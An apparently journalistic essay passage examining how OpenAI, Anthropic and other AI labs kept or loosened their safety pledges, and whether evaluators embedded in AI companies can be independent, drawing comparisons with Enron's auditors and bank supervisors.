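In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. In reply to Leike, Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

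The promise was less generous than it sounded, because it covered only a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and tripled its supply every year, it would have 2,700 by July 2026, and the promised 20 units would be less than 1% of that. OpenAI still failed to keep the promise, at a time when ChatGPT's success had made chips scarce.

The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that it has time to supply the computing power. But the team that was supposed to use it no longer exists. Altman may well have meant the promise when OpenAI made it. As with pledges to slow down, the benefits came at once, in good publicity and in researchers who wanted to join, while the obligation came due later and competed with the needs of paying customers.

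### Anthropic's promise to stop

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out safeguards for each level of danger a model might reach. The company promised to stop training more capable models if its models became dangerous before the safeguards were ready. The promise did not depend on what its rivals were doing.

Amodei spoke proudly of the policy at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He said other companies had followed Anthropic's example within months, and he contrasted its record with theirs. "So far, fingers crossed, I think our commitments have held up pretty well," he said.

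The companies kept their promises fairly well. In May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, it kept its promise and released the model with the stricter safeguards its policy required. A few days earlier, however, it had made that promise easier to keep by narrowing the security standard to exclude theft by some of its own staff.

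The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to stop. Under the new policy, if it has a significant lead over its competitors, it will delay a dangerous model until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has that lead. If rivals are level with it, it doesn't have to wait. Kaplan told Time magazine that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training while others raced ahead. Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

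Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She thought even the original policy had focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots already do.

Kaplan's reasoning is the coordination argument again, and it may be correct. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals, and the old promise was valuable because it didn't depend on what they did. Researchers joined the company and outsiders trusted it partly for that reason. Anthropic removed the promise less than two months before it announced Mythos Preview, when its models were getting close to posing the dangers the policy covered. It deserves some credit for changing the policy openly, since a company that quietly ignored its own rules would be harder to hold to account.

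The other companies have not done better. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report only weeks later, although it had promised the White House that it would publish such reports for its major models. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for finishing its safety policy.

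Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force it to act. That seems fair, and the revised policy makes its behaviour easier to predict. A company that promises to use its lead for safety work can be expected to delay its next model when it is ahead, as Anthropic did in November, but not to keep waiting once OpenAI or Google has caught up.

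### Whether embedded evaluators can be independent

Several of these promises are hard to check from outside, which is why Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies. Evaluators could see when Anthropic had planned to start a training run and whether its researchers leave a new model alone for 14 days. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

They could also verify the figures that companies publish about themselves. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pachocki had published OpenAI's record in November. He suggested that companies adopt common limits on loss and promise not to cross each one until they understood and could monitor their models well enough. Such limits would make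 "pacing" measurable. But a company could stay within them and still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning, which pre-training loss doesn't measure. It could also publish false figures if nobody inside the company was checking.

Karpf's doubts about the evaluators' independence start with pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the people at the next desk earn for similar work, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually, and people who hope to be hired may not write harsh reports. If they earn as much as Anthropic's staff, he thinks the money will come from the company's backers.

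Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who are in the banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen's staff had offices in Enron's building, and many of them later worked for Enron.

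He cites another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too understaffed to restrain it, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. The point about staff is hard to deny, because the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to rely heavily on AI agents.

Their report embarrassed OpenAI, and that is still some reason to think better of METR. METR's finding about Anthropic's speed is weaker evidence of independence. The finding worried people who fear recursive self-improvement, but a company about to sell shares might be happy for investors to read that it was improving its models twice as fast as before.

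The proposal in Amodei's November essay would answer part of Karpf's objection. It would legally require every frontier company to admit evaluators, so Anthropic could no longer send them away when it liked. But the law would also have to settle who chooses and pays the evaluators, and the draft bill Anthropic gave Congress in October would have let companies pay them directly.

Congress faced a similar problem after Enron. In 2002 it banned accounting firms from selling most other services to the companies they audit, and took the choice of auditor away from the managers whose accounts are being checked. It also barred a firm from auditing a company whose top finance officers had worked on that audit within the previous year. Lawmakers could write similar rules for AI evaluators and pay the evaluators from a levy on the whole industry.

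Government backing alone is not enough, though. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had stationed at Goldman Sachs, said the New York Fed fired her in 2012 because she refused to soften her criticism of Goldman's conflict-of-interest rules. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. She later released recordings in which her colleagues sounded reluctant to confront Goldman.

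An AI company can make its evaluators more credible without waiting for a law. It can sign a contract that lets them publish their findings without its permission and requires it to pay a large penalty if it dismisses them early. Signing would be far riskier for a company that planned to break its promises than for one with nothing to hide.
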